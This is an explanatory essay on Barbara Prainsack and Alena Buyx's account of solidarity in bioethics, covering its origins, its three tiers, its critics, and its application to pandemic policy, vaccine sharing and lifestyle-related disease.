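# Barbara Prainsack and Alena Buyx on solidarity in bioethics and governance

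## Why bioethics needed a definition of solidarity

Barbara Prainsack, a political scientist, and Alena Buyx, a medical ethicist, define solidarity as the practice of accepting burdens to help others in whom one recognises a similarity that matters in the situation. They first set out this account in *Solidarity* (2011), a report for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that advises policymakers on ethical issues in biology and medicine, and revised it in their 2017 book, *Solidarity in Biomedicine and Beyond*. Public authorities appeal to solidarity when they ask people to pay for a stranger's treatment or accept a burden for a stranger's health. A clear definition makes it possible to check whether such an appeal is sound.

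### From joint debt to fellowship

The word "solidarity" goes back to Roman law, under which several people could owe a debt *in solidum*. Each was liable for the whole sum, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* (2023) explains. In their 2017 book, Prainsack and Buyx note a similar rule in classical Greece, where members of a household were sometimes jointly liable for any member's debts.

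French revolutionaries took the idea into politics in the late eighteenth century, though mostly under the name *fraternité*, or brotherhood. *Solidarité* became common in the nineteenth century, when people were looking for something to replace the ties of church, family and guild that markets had weakened. Auguste Comte, often called the father of sociology, recommended solidarity as a remedy for a society that was breaking up into separate individuals. Émile Durkheim, writing in 1893, was more interested in explaining what held societies together. He argued that a sense of sameness bound people in early societies, because they did the same work and faced the same threats ("mechanical" solidarity). In industrial societies, people depend on one another because they do different work ("organic" solidarity). Later writers inherited both Comte's use of solidarity as a recommendation and Durkheim's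 use of it as an explanation.

Christian and socialist writers gave the term "solidarity" much of its moral force. Christian authors modelled it on the friars of Catholic orders, who lived communally and helped each other as equals. Socialists held that workers shared interests because they occupied the same place in the economy, and that they owed each other help across national borders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marx and Engels never used the word in their systematic writings, but it appears in their speeches and letters. In 1872 Marx called it the basic principle of the International, the workers' association. Prainsack and Buyx (2016), in *Thinking ethical and regulatory frameworks in medicine from the perspective of solidarity*, find some common elements in these varied traditions: people feel bound together, they help each other in hardship, and they relate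 as equals when one helps another, whatever their other differences.

The word "solidarity" was appealing from early on partly because it was broad. In *Solidarity: The Social History of an Idea in Nineteenth Century France*, Hayward (1959) traced its popularity to its eclectic character and wrote that it became "the skeleton-key to all social problems".

### A field built around the individual

The best-known framework in bioethics, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, consists of four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. In its introduction to the *Solidarity* project, the Nuffield Council observed that approaches of this kind, which mainly protect individuals, are of limited value for questions about whole populations. Consent to an operation is largely a matter between patient and surgeon, but a person's choice about vaccination also changes the risks that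 others face.

Prainsack and Buyx found no chapter on solidarity in the standard bioethics handbooks. When bioethicists used the word, they did so mainly in four debates.

After the SARS outbreak of 2003, Françoise Baylis and colleagues argued that people become who they are through relations with others, and that public health ethics therefore needed a "relational" solidarity that extended to distant strangers. The Nuffield Council had trouble settling on a term. In its 2007 report on public health, it considered "solidarity" but preferred "community". In its 2009 report on dementia, it made solidarity a central value and described people as "fellow-travellers" with duties to support each other.

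A second debate concerned healthcare systems, above all in Europe, where writers used solidarity to explain why the healthy and the sick should pay into one fund. Some distinguished "risk solidarity", in which an insurer covers everyone on the same terms whatever their risk of illness, from "income solidarity", in which the better-off pay more to subsidise care for the rest. A newer phrase, "lifestyle solidarity", means offering equal terms to people whose way of life puts them at risk.

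Appeals to solidarity in global health were broader and less specific. UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights (2005) mentions solidarity three times but never defines it.

The rest of the debate was about differences between Europe and America. Hans-Martin Sass thought people in the Anglo-American philosophical tradition found solidarity hard to understand, whereas Floris Tomasini warned Europeans against spending too much time defining their principles in opposition to the Americans. Prainsack and Buyx attributed the term's marginal role in North America to political history, particularly its association with party politics opposed to liberal rhetoric. Even supporters of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which reformed American health insurance, did not appeal to solidarity.

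### How the 2011 report came about

The Council wanted a systematic account of these uses and funded it jointly with the Nuffield Foundation and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. Prainsack held a six-month fellowship in 2011. Buyx, then the Council's Assistant Director, oversaw the project and co-wrote the text. Prainsack linked the work to the economic crisis of the time, when many people felt that solidarity was in decline.

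Between February and May, Prainsack and Buyx searched for works with "solidarity" in the title, keywords or abstract. They examined the 1,000 most recent, which went back to 2009, by reading the abstracts of articles and the cover texts or contents pages of books. They kept only works that dealt with solidarity in bioethics or public health ethics, or that discussed the concept in substance. Most of the discarded works used the word only in passing, for instance to claim a wider relevance for their topic. They also examined the 100 most cited works of any date so as not to miss older classics. A targeted search for "solidarity" together with "bioethics", covering 2005 to early 2011, found 51 more works, all of which they analysed.

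The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Solidarity* (2011) describes two workshops that supplemented the reading. At the first, on 13 May, specialists in fields from law to theology discussed, among other things, whether people had misused or overused the term "solidarity". At the second, on 7 July, participants considered how the analysis might apply to particular policies.

The report presents only its authors' views. The Council adopts its own reports, which an expert working party helps to prepare over about eighteen months, but it did not adopt this one. The authors also acknowledge limits in their evidence, since they relied on literature in English and their history covers only Europe and North America.

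### Describing and demanding

Prainsack and Buyx found little explicit discussion of solidarity, but they thought the idea was far more widespread than the word. This second finding rests more on judgement than on counting, because a keyword search cannot show how often people discuss solidarity without naming it. They suggested that where strong welfare states and traditions of volunteering exist, people take solidarity for granted and name it only when it is threatened. They based this explanation partly on workshop conversations and unsystematic reading. They also acknowledged that welfare states had been under strain for years, so if this explanation was right, bioethicists should have been mentioning solidarity more often than they were.

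Prainsack and Buyx's more important finding was that writers sometimes appealed to solidarity instead of explaining why a proposal was fair or worthwhile. Some bioethicists used the word descriptively, for the fact that members of a group hold together. Others used it normatively, to call for more mutual support. The problem arises when an author moves from the first use to the second without giving a reason. For example, someone might argue that citizens already share a health service, that they are therefore in solidarity, and that they should therefore accept a new burden. This argument goes from a fact to a demand without justifying the burden. Prainsack and Buyx cite Jørgen Husted's observation that in the 1990s both supporters and opponents of letting insurers use genetic information based their claims on solidarity.

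Some critics concluded that the term was too flawed to keep using. Klaus Peter Rippe distinguished the mutual help of families, neighbourhoods and villages from "project-related" solidarity, in which strangers support a shared cause, such as help for children with cancer. He doubted that one word should cover such different relationships. He called the concept "theoretically unfruitful and even misleading", complained that it blurred into charity, and proposed abandoning the term so that people could see the individual phenomena again. Darryl Gunson argued that people can follow an instruction to respect human dignity more or less unconditionally, but that an instruction to "be solidaristic" makes no sense until they know with whom and about what. Nicholas Capaldi objected on political grounds, arguing that solidarity treats people as identical with the communities they come from and undermines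 liberal culture.

Prainsack and Buyx dismissed Capaldi's argument as a caricature, since most writers who stress social ties say only that those ties help to form a person. They took Rippe more seriously, as a warning against using the label mechanically, but rejected his charge of vagueness. They thought solidarity was complex and many-layered, and so could be defined. In *The place of solidarity in public health ethics*, Dawson and Jennings (2012) also defended the concept, arguing that a failure of imagination about solidarity is no argument against taking it seriously. To answer Rippe, someone still has to define solidarity and show that the definition picks out something that "charity" or "altruism" does not.

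Prainsack and Buyx wanted their definition to combine the descriptive and normative uses of the term. They call it descriptive because it helps an observer decide whether a practice counts as solidarity, and normative because it presupposes that relations with others partly shape each person. From this they infer that political arrangements that take those relations into account are typically preferable. The claim that the definition is normative is the weaker one, because they also say that a liberal who thinks individuals exist prior to their social ties could accept it. If so, the normative content comes from a separate theory of the person, which such a liberal can reject. Confusion about the term also continued after the report. *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* (2022) still describes a literature in which scholars treat the concept sometimes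 as descriptive and sometimes as normative, and often leave it undefined.

### Charity, altruism and reciprocity

Prainsack and Buyx use an example from the bioethicist Ruth Chadwick to help distinguish solidarity from related concepts. Two passengers sit side by side on a delayed plane, and both are about to miss their connections. One offers the other her phone so that he can make new arrangements when they land. She bears a small cost because she sees that they are in the same predicament.

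In charity, the better-off give to the worse-off, who have no claim to the help. If the phone's owner had a guaranteed seat on a later flight and lent her phone out of pity for a stranded stranger, "charity" would be the better word. In the original case she may be far richer than her neighbour, but her wealth doesn't matter because both are stranded. The difference matters politically because a donor decides how much to give and to whom, whereas people who recognise a shared vulnerability may come to accept each other's needs as claims and turn those claims into rights.

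The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a disagreement among philosophers over whether one-way help, such as lending the phone, counts as solidarity. Andrea Sangiovanni, who co-wrote the entry, holds that solidarity requires people to act together against a shared adversity, which would exclude a passenger who merely lends her phone. Avery Kolers takes nearly the opposite view, that solidarity is always one-sided and consists in deferring to the group one supports. Prainsack and Buyx take a position between these two, requiring symmetry in the respect that matters but allowing the help itself to go one way.

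Solidarity is harder to distinguish from altruism. An altruist acts for another's benefit without legal obligation and without expecting a return. She might lend her phone to anyone who needed it, even someone whose situation had nothing in common with hers, whereas the passenger in the example responds to a situation she shares. The 2011 report describes altruism somewhat inconsistently, in one chapter as focused on specific relationships between individuals and in the next as a general attitude towards everyone. A firmer difference is that nobody can compel altruism, but a community can write solidarity into its rules, as when travellers set up a common fund for missed connections and bind themselves to pay into it.

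Reciprocity means giving and receiving things of equal value. If the owner lends her phone because her neighbour has promised her a place in his taxi, the two have made a trade. The return may also be indirect, as when she lends it in the hope that some other traveller will help her one day. Most health insurance involves both kinds of exchange, so the contrast between reciprocity and solidarity is the most important one for policy. Prainsack and Buyx accept that people who practise solidarity may benefit from it, and they think that indirect reciprocity can stabilise solidaristic institutions, but they don't call it solidarity when self-interest is the main motive. Their definition therefore requires judging motives. In 2011 they had objected to the philosopher Matti Häyry's definition, "non-calculating co-operation", partly because motives are hard to assess. An observer might guess why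 one passenger lent a phone but can't do this for millions of people who pay insurance contributions, so at that scale it is more practical to ask whether the rules make help depend on what each person has paid in.

Häyry (2020), in *COVID-19: Another Look at Solidarity*, later defined solidarity narrowly, including reciprocity, spontaneity and free choice but excluding state control and contracts. By that definition, the passenger's offer might count as solidarity, but a tax-funded health service would not. Prainsack and Buyx had already answered this kind of restriction with the example of parents, who are legally obliged in many countries to feed their children. Few people infer that parents do so only because the law requires it. An act can therefore be both legally required and motivated by fellow feeling, though showing that a particular law expresses solidarity takes further argument.

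## The definition and the three tiers

### What the definitions require

In 2011 Prainsack and Buyx defined solidarity as "shared practices reflecting a collective commitment to carry 'costs'" to help other people. By 2016 they had reworded this as "an enacted commitment to carry the 'costs'" of "assisting others with whom a person or persons recognise similarity in a relevant ...". They kept this version almost word for word in their 2017 book.

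Both definitions describe solidarity as something people do. Someone who sees an injured stranger and imagines the pain feels empathy, but she practises solidarity only if she stops to help. The philosopher David Heyd, in *Solidarity: A Local, Partial and Reflective Emotion* (2015), instead classes solidarity as a feeling, though one that depends on beliefs and common causes. Prainsack and Buyx allow that a feeling may come first, but don't require one, since a person can also help out of habit or after a purely rational decision.

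"Costs" covers any contribution, whether financial, social, emotional or other. Giving up a seat on the bus and donating an organ both count. A neighbour who wins an award for her volunteer work has still practised solidarity if self-interest was not her main motive. In one sentence of the 2016 article, Prainsack and Buyx appear to contradict this by writing that a practice "should be called solidaristic" if reciprocity is its decisive or only motive. The word "not" is almost certainly missing, because the sentence refers back to the passage that rules out self-interest as the main motive. Pot (2022), in *Epistemic solidarity in medicine and healthcare*, also explains that their definition excludes help given mainly for personal benefit.

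"Similarity in a relevant respect" means that a person sees herself as sharing something with another that matters in the situation. In Prainsack and Buyx's 2016 example, a student helps a colleague prepare for an exam because she knows what exam anxiety is like. They may differ in religion and politics, but that has no bearing on the exam. The situation also determines which of a person's identities matters. The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi had asked whether a black lesbian professor in the United States should identify with black people everywhere, with women, with gay people or with academics, given that none of these labels compels her to act. Prainsack and Buyx reply that she doesn't have to choose in the abstract, because the relevant similarity depends on what she is doing at the time.

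Need determines who receives the help. For example, a woman who has recovered from a serious illness may send money to patients in a distant country whom she has never met. She acts because she shares an experience with them, and they receive the money because they now need support.

The core definition of 2011 did not mention similarity. The word appeared only in a separate definition of help between individuals, although Prainsack and Buyx added that recognising similarity mattered at every level. The revised definition makes this recognition an explicit condition of all solidarity, including solidarity in groups and laws. The 2011 definition also required a "shared" practice and a "collective" commitment, even though Prainsack and Buyx counted one person's help to another as solidarity. Dawson and Jennings pointed out this inconsistency, and the revised definition removes it by dropping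 both words, so that a single person can satisfy the definition. Prainsack and Buyx attribute the changes to colleagues' feedback and their own attempts to apply the idea to practical cases, but they don't say which comment led to which change.

### From one patient to a public service

Prainsack and Buyx arrange solidaristic practices in three tiers, from least to most formal. Practices concerning an illness, for example, can move from one tier to the next.

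Tier 1 is interpersonal solidarity. In an example from 2011, a woman signs up for a charity run to raise money for cancer research at the suggestion of a colleague who survived colon cancer. She has never had the disease, but her sister survived it too, and her act counts as solidarity because her sister's illness gave the disease personal meaning for her.

Tier 2 is group solidarity, in which this kind of help has become normal conduct. People with the disease form a self-help group, exchange information about living with it and organise events to fund research. Over time they develop common values and expectations about how members should treat each other. Prainsack and Buyx call this "arguably" the most prominent tier.

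Tier 3 is institutionalised solidarity, which people have written into contracts, laws or administrative rules. For colon cancer, an example would be a public health service that pays for every patient's treatment out of taxes. Help no longer depends on knowing a patient. The relevant similarity is also much broader, because most taxpayers have no experience of colon cancer and share with the patients only the risk of falling ill. Prainsack and Buyx's other examples include contracts between private parties and international treaties.

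Many practices never reach the higher tiers, and Prainsack and Buyx don't think all of them should. Small communities can often react to local changes faster and more effectively than a state can. Friendship, which also involves mutual help, has no second or third tier because it consists of bonds between particular people.

### When a law outlives the practice

A law can remain in force after the practices that led to it have faded. In the colon cancer example, the health service would still pay for treatment and the state would still collect taxes, but citizens might have begun to blame patients for their illness. Prainsack and Buyx (2012), in *Solidarity in Contemporary Bioethics*, explain crises of solidarity by this pattern, in which formal arrangements continue although the practices between individuals and within communities have "broken away". In their report a year earlier, they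 noted that some scholars saw welfare states in this condition. Atuire and Hassoun (2023), in *Rethinking solidarity towards equity in global health*, describe a similar process. As people forget why an earlier generation set up a national health system, paying for it can start to feel like coercion unless something renews their motivation.

It is unclear whether such a law still counts as solidarity. The revised definition requires people to recognise a similarity and act on it, and taxpayers who resent the patients do not recognise one. In 2011 Prainsack and Buyx could point to the law's origins, because they held that every tier 3 arrangement had grown out of tiers 1 and 2. In their 2017 book they weakened this claim, writing that lower tiers had "typically – but not always" come first.

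Dove (2017), in *Book review*, found a footnote in the same book that seems to suggest the opposite. In it, Prainsack and Buyx call individual practices that involve choice "a vital precondition" for solidaristic laws. Dove asks whether they would call a law that did not develop from such practices illegitimate, because it fails to reflect the society's norms and practices.

The two statements in the book are consistent if "precondition" means a condition for a law's survival, not for its origin. The 2016 article supports this reading. Prainsack and Buyx say there that solidaristic practices may emerge at any tier without supportive political and economic structures, but that they would then hang "in thin air" and be unlikely to flourish. A law with no history of mutual help behind it would therefore be fragile, and one could reasonably doubt whether to call it solidarity. It could still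 be legitimate, because a parliament may have good reasons of justice to pay for the treatment of a disease whose sufferers few voters identify with, and those reasons don't depend on such a history.

### Relational personhood and autonomy

Solidarity involves carrying burdens for a group, and Prainsack and Buyx argue that whether this threatens individual autonomy depends on how one understands a person. In the liberal view, individuals exist before their social ties and decide which ones to act on. Such a person can still choose solidarity, either by joining a group whose members help each other or because someone gives her a good reason to help. A government has to persuade her to act in solidarity and cannot simply demand it.

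In the relational view, family, friends and community help make people who they are, so a person's interests already involve other people. Solidarity is therefore part of being human before people make it a goal. Neither the individual's interests nor the community's automatically take priority.

Prainsack and Buyx see no necessary conflict between solidarity and autonomy because their definition fits both views. Their argument works best for tiers 1 and 2, where people can usually refuse to take part. At tier 3, the state also collects contributions from people who have not been persuaded, and a liberal would still want a justification for compelling them.

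Prainsack and Buyx seem to have committed themselves more firmly to the relational view over time. In 2011 they described it as an influence on their definition. In a passage from their 2017 book that Dove quotes, they write that it "underpins" their concept, and they reject the idea that every action is either self-serving or done purely for others. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger, they argue, may do so partly for her own sake. This explains why an act can count as solidarity even if it benefits the helper. But it also makes motives, which are already hard to judge, harder to sort into self-interest and concern for others.

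### Similarity and exclusion

If solidarity depends on recognising a similarity, people who seem different may receive none. Prainsack and Buyx gave the standard example themselves in 2011. Someone who has never liked gambling and has no tendency towards addiction, they wrote, will never see a gambling addict's vulnerability as potentially her own. She might still help the addict, but her help would be closer to charity or altruism than to solidarity.

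O'Neill (2022), in *Towards Conjoint Solidarity in Healthcare*, argues that this kind of exclusion could impede care. Doctors may identify with other doctors against their patients' interests, healthy people may not bond strongly with the sick, and the young may fail to relate to the old. O'Neill proposes "conjoint solidarity", in which patients and professionals all accept a duty to help one another achieve better healthcare outcomes. This shared goal, rather than similarity, unites the group. Doctors and patients practise conjoint solidarity by pooling what they know and making decisions together.

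A shared goal can exclude people too, as one of O'Neill's own cases suggests. A 2013 public inquiry into severe failures of care at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, found that the trust had been committed to winning "Foundation Trust" status, which would give it more independence within the health service. O'Neill suggests that this shared commitment may have led staff to exclude those who did not share it, including colleagues who tried to raise the poor standards of care. Conjoint solidarity avoids this problem only because nearly everyone wants better healthcare. A similarity that nearly everyone shares, such as being liable to fall ill, would avoid it equally well.

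Heyd would not accept such a broad similarity, because he thinks solidarity always involves a contrast between "us" and "them". In his view, people with AIDS can form a solidary group, since they campaign together for research money and against discrimination at work. The sick in general can't, because everyone is ill at some time. He concludes that solidarity has no central role in bioethics. Prainsack and Buyx can resist this conclusion, since their definition doesn't require an opposing group. But Heyd does identify a practical weakness, which is that people may know that anyone can fall ill and still feel no connection with a particular patient.

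Prainsack and Buyx's main answer to the charge of exclusion is that perceived similarity is "subjective, but not arbitrary". The student in their example would not have helped her anxious colleague if she had noticed only that the colleague belonged to a social elite she despised. But politics affects what people notice. Citizens come to see immigrants as different from themselves when public debate focuses on what the state spends on immigrants, and are more likely to see what they have in common when it focuses on how hard most immigrants work to build a decent life. The 2017 book therefore recommends fostering social practices that emphasise similarity. O'Neill also cites a 2020 article in which Prainsack gave similarities more weight than differences, but replies that people who don't meet the condition still risk exclusion.

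O'Neill is right about this. Prainsack and Buyx explain how exclusion arises and what might reduce it, but their answer doesn't protect the gambler with whom nobody yet identifies. For that they need a separate standard, and Pot reports that they have one, which they call "sensible inclusivity". Under it, solidarity is desirable only if it doesn't leave outsiders with disadvantages that substantially constrain their lives. A health service that refused to treat addicts would fail this standard but could still be an example of solidarity among everyone else, so the standard doesn't follow from the definition.

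### Whether solidarity needs costs

Dawson and Jennings don't think solidarity has to involve costs, although people who practise it may face criticism, arrest or violence. For them, solidarity begins with "standing up beside" someone, a public act in which a person identifies with another's position and tries to correct a disadvantage or injustice. People may stand up *for* others by speaking on their behalf, or stand up *with* them as equals who are open to other ways of living. They identify with the other person most strongly when they stand up *as* the other, but even then they don't have to give up their differences.

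Part of this disagreement is about the word "cost". Dawson and Jennings mean harms a supporter might suffer, whereas Prainsack and Buyx count any contribution, including time and effort. For them, a woman who gives up an afternoon to join a patients' protest bears a cost even if nothing bad happens to her. If cost is defined this broadly, the objection fails, but the condition also rules out very little, because almost every action takes some effort. The condition is more useful on Pot's reading, in which accepting a cost shows that a person is not acting chiefly for her own benefit.

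The more serious disagreement between Prainsack and Buyx and Dawson and Jennings is about what solidarity is for. Dawson and Jennings include the aim of correcting disadvantage or injustice in the concept, whereas Prainsack and Buyx do not. In 2011, Prainsack and Buyx accepted that a person who joins a belligerent separatist army because she identifies with its members could be practising solidarity, even though most people would not see this as beneficial.

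Dawson and Jennings also disagree with Prainsack and Buyx about where solidarity starts. They regard tier 2 as its core and ask why one person's willingness to donate bone marrow isn't simply altruism. Prainsack and Buyx can answer that a donor may recognise something of her own situation in the patient's. But if she would donate to anyone, regardless of what they had in common, Dawson and Jennings are right that "altruism" is the better word.

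### Whether solidarity obliges anyone

Atuire and Hassoun want a concept of solidarity that implies what people ought to do. A definition that covers a separatist army can't do that by itself. They draw on African philosophers who hold that relations with others are essential to being a person. The Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti expressed this as "I am, because we are". Some of these philosophers, including the Ghanaian Kwame Gyekye, also hold that people earn personhood in the full moral sense by acting well towards others. Atuire and Hassoun stress that not all Africans hold these views and that similar ideas exist elsewhere.

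Atuire and Hassoun regard Prainsack and Buyx's account as the closest to their own in bioethics, but they make one important change. Prainsack and Buyx say that solidaristic practices express who a person is and wants to be. Atuire and Hassoun replace "wants to be" with "ought to be", which makes solidarity a duty to work together so that everyone fares well enough. In their view, anyone who can't secure a minimally good life is entitled to help from others, as long as helping doesn't endanger the helpers' own ability to live such a life.

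Atuire and Hassoun object in particular to a passage in the 2017 book that says justice imposes universal duties and solidarity is the "putty" filling some of the gaps. They think this makes solidarity optional, which lets a rich country present its obligation to help a poor one as generosity. They would rather call solidarity "cement". Prainsack and Buyx draw the distinction because they think nobody can mandate solidarity the way a state can mandate duties of justice. This is hard to reconcile with tier 3, which consists largely of rules that people must obey. The two claims are compatible if a law can enforce a contribution but can't make people recognise their similarity to those it helps.

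Atuire and Hassoun demand more in their own account than they try to justify. They acknowledge that they do not defend the claim that people should practise solidarity, and they start from the relational view of the person. They therefore give someone who rejects that view no reason to help others.

Johnson, Abdool Karim and Silva (2026), in *Beyond Good and Bad*, take the opposite approach. They treat solidarity as a descriptive term and argue that calling a public health measure solidaristic doesn't show that it is right. Employers who exploit their workers may act in solidarity with each other, just as the workers may. Johnson and colleagues also cite Prainsack's 2026 book, *States of Solidarity*, on how solidarity within a small group often compromises solidarity with a wider population. They say one should judge a measure by asking directly whether it is just and protects health. Pot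 prefers to keep moral approval as part of the concept, and applies the word only to desirable practices that change some aspect of society or have effects beyond the immediate situation. Her version excludes the separatist army, but probably also the student who helps a colleague with an exam.

Prainsack and Buyx's definition fits the descriptive view better than the normative claims they make for it. In 2016 they wrote that solidarity is not an intrinsic good, and that the concept's normative value lies in encouraging "non-calculating mutual support". This resembles Häyry's phrase "non-calculating co-operation", which they had criticised five years earlier. Such support is often valuable, but members of a separatist army can give it to each other as readily as patients can.

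## What the concept supports in health policy

Prainsack and Buyx judge a health policy by asking whether the people who bear its burdens can recognise a relevant similarity with the people it helps. In their 2011 report, they used this test to reject solidarity as a justification for compulsory vaccination in a pandemic and to defend treating smokers and obese patients on the same terms as everyone else. Their 2017 book extends the approach to organ donation and personalised medicine.

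### Uneven risks in a pandemic

The 2011 report uses the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10 as its example. The virus killed an estimated 18,000 or more people, far fewer than health authorities had expected. Vaccination rates stayed low in most industrialised countries, where some people thought the vaccine unnecessary and others feared its side effects.

Prainsack and Buyx argued that people face different risks in a pandemic. An elderly person may die, while a healthy young adult without children has little to fear, and a pandemic is too short for these differences to even out. The young adult may wash her hands more often or stay at home with a fever to protect others. She is less likely to accept a vaccine that she believes is more dangerous to her than the disease, because she doesn't see herself as sharing other people's risk. Prainsack and Buyx therefore considered interpersonal solidarity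 too weak to support a law that compels everyone. They thought a government could still justify compulsion by appealing to its duty to protect the vulnerable, although it should avoid coercion whenever possible.

Prainsack and Buyx reached the same conclusion about triage, in which doctors decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone. If doctors prioritize the patients who would die soonest, others have to wait and may die as a result. Nobody can assume that a patient would accept this risk for a stranger whose chances differ from her own.

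School closures, by contrast, met the report's test for solidarity. Parents are similar in a relevant respect because any of their children might catch the disease, and they already keep sick children at home to protect others. But closures also keep healthy children at home, and the report notes that they force parents, mostly mothers, to miss work. This burden varies with a parent's job and childcare, perhaps as much as the risk of serious illness varies between people. The argument therefore works best for closures that burden most parents about equally.

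The conclusion about vaccination depends on counting only the risks people face during one outbreak. But the healthy young adult will grow old and may then need protection herself. Prainsack and Buyx concede in a footnote that, on this longer view, emergency protection could count as an obligation of solidarity. They take the longer view when they discuss states. Most countries share the risk that a future pandemic will reach them, so a country that has escaped the current one can still recognise a similarity with a country that hasn't.

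Prainsack and Buyx treat citizens differently from states because they doubt that knowing in the abstract that you may be at risk one day would persuade you to accept side effects now. But they also observe that governments rarely look beyond the next election, which makes states no better than citizens at acting on distant risks. They think countries will help each other when helping demands little of them, for example by sharing data about outbreaks, and will hesitate when it demands a lot and brings little immediate benefit. Since no world government can compel states to help, they recommend that negotiators emphasise the shared risk.

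### What people did in 2020

During COVID-19, researchers could see whether people at low risk would accept burdens to help people at high risk. Kieslich, Fiske and colleagues (2023), in *Solidarity during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed 643 interviews with residents of nine European countries. The team, which included Prainsack, interviewed people in April and May 2020 and the same participants again in October. Interviewers asked how people protected themselves and supported others. Their guide left out the word "solidarity" so that participants would not simply give the expected answers. The researchers then looked for practices that fitted Prainsack and Buyx's definition.

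In the spring, people shopped for elderly neighbours, set up WhatsApp groups for their streets and telephoned those who lived alone. Many also said they followed the rules to protect people at greater risk. One Austrian participant worried more about infecting the older generation than about falling ill. These answers are evidence against the 2011 argument, because people who thought they were fairly safe accepted large restrictions to protect people in more danger. They may have recognised a different similarity, such as belonging to the same family or neighbourhood, which the 2011 argument gave little weight.

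Solidarity sometimes meant breaking lockdown rules. A participant in Belgium invited a lonely friend to dinner every day, although this was forbidden, because leaving him alone seemed worse.

By October, many participants had given up some of these practices. Some found them too hard to keep up for financial, social or psychological reasons, while others said older people were going out again and needed less help. Participants also wanted more from their governments, such as better pay for health workers or a universal basic income. Many criticized the evening applause for health workers, which cost almost nothing and in most countries did not lead to more money for hospitals.

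Kieslich and colleagues conclude that solidarity between individuals can't last without support from institutions. The interviews are consistent with this but can't establish it, because the sample was not random and weak government support was only one possible reason for the decline in solidarity. People's need for help had also fallen by October.

*Understanding Pandemic Solidarity* (Johnson, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), a smaller study that Prainsack also co-authored, examined 35 interviews that the team conducted in England and Scotland in April 2020, during the first British lockdown. Two-thirds of the participants had been through higher education, about twice the national share. More than half had practised, received or witnessed solidarity. One participant delivered medicines to about 15 homes twice a week, and another bought no protective equipment so that health workers would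 have enough. But participants complained just as much about a lack of solidarity, especially about stockpiling and rule-breaking. One participant refused to look after a friend's children for an hour because she was afraid of infection.

Johnson and colleagues say their data "seem to support" the 2011 view that whole populations won't accept the costs of containment out of solidarity. This evidence is modest because both studies ended before vaccination campaigns began in Europe, so they could not show whether low-risk people would get vaccinated for the sake of others. The lockdowns were also compulsory, so it is hard to tell whether people accepted them willingly or only because they had to.

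The British interviews also raise a problem for the definition of solidarity, because the researchers often couldn't tell what people had given up to help others. Clapping for health workers takes only a few minutes, yet people meant it as support. The researchers found it equally hard to separate motives, since participants wanted to avoid infection both for their own sake and to keep from burdening the health service.

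### Vaccine sharing between states

COVAX, an international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, tested solidarity between states. Its slogan, "no one is safe, unless everyone is safe", made the kind of appeal to shared risk that Prainsack and Buyx had recommended. But according to Wang (2025), in *Global Health Solidarity*, wealthy countries secured several doses per resident while low-income countries remained largely unvaccinated. COVAX struggled to raise enough money to help vaccinate even 20% of the world's population. Strive Masiyiwa, the African Union's special envoy, compared rich countries to villagers who take control of the baker during a drought and make everyone else ask them for bread.

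In *Rethinking solidarity towards equity in global health*, Atuire and Hassoun suggest that treating solidarity as optional helps explain this outcome, since a rich country could support COVAX and still keep vaccines for its own population. They think states could develop sanctions for failures of solidarity, but don't say what these would be. Without sanctions, a duty of solidarity might have changed little. Wang points out that the World Health Organization's *Solidarity Call to Action* produced no binding commitments to share technology or waive patents.

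COVAX supports Prainsack and Buyx's prediction that states would hesitate when help was expensive, but it casts doubt on their remedy of emphasising shared risk. A government that fears a pandemic has a reason to vaccinate people abroad but a more urgent reason to vaccinate its own citizens first, so emphasising the risk can encourage hoarding as well as sharing. Wang adds that appeals to self-interest fail altogether for diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect poorer regions.

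Wang also questions whether solidarity can extend across borders, citing the 2011 report's statement that it has "limited" possibilities in pandemics. But Prainsack and Buyx were referring to citizens, and in the same report they were more hopeful about states.

### Lifestyle disease and access by need

The 2011 report also considers whether a public health service should give lower priority to people whose behaviour may have made them ill. Prainsack and Buyx restate the case for doing so using their own definition of solidarity. Someone who exercises, eats carefully and attends every screening may resent a neighbour who does none of these things. She no longer sees herself as similar to him, and so sees no reason to pay for his diabetes treatment.

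Prainsack and Buyx reply in part that researchers can show that overeating makes diabetes more common in a population, but can rarely show that it caused a particular patient's illness. Genes, upbringing and poverty also contribute, and some obese people may have an inherited tendency not to feel full.

Prainsack and Buyx also argue that singling out a few visible risks is arbitrary. Someone who eats carefully may be a nervous driver, or may develop a disease that costs far more to treat than her neighbour's diabetes. Nobody could list every health risk in a nation and rank people by their totals. Everyone carries a mixture of risks, most of them unknown, and the two neighbours are alike in this respect. Prainsack and Buyx therefore conclude that access to care should depend on need.

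This argument shows that any ranking by lifestyle would be incomplete, but such a ranking could still be useful, because a known risk such as heavy smoking can be large enough to matter whatever else is unknown. The argument also fits poorly with the one about pandemics. A young adult who refuses a vaccine and a jogger who refuses to pay for smokers are alike in that neither sees a similarity with the people they could help. Prainsack and Buyx accept the young adult's view as a limit on what solidarity can justify, but they call the jogger's view an "unwarranted denial of sameness". They could defend the difference by saying that the young adult is correct about her risk and the jogger is not, but their conclusion would then depend on the facts about risk rather than on the solidarity people actually feel or practise.

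### The Condliff case

Prainsack and Buyx apply this view to a legal case. Condliff, a severely obese man with diabetes, asked his primary care trust, the local body that paid for his NHS treatment, to fund a gastric bypass. His body mass index was 45. The trust funded the operation only for patients at 50 or above, although non-binding national guidelines set the threshold at 35. Condliff used a wheelchair, rarely left home and couldn't wash or dress himself. He asked the trust to make an exception because of his social circumstances, and sued when it refused. The court upheld the refusal without deciding whether he was responsible for his weight. It held that the trust could disregard non-clinical factors if it treated patients consistently.

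Prainsack and Buyx support the trust. If officials may count a patient's social circumstances in his favour, they may also count them against him. They then have to decide which ways of life deserve sympathy and whether, for example, to penalise an athlete for a sports injury. Investigating individual claims also takes money away from treatment. Prainsack and Buyx therefore regard accepting a general rule, even to one's own disadvantage, as a contribution to a service that helps everyone.

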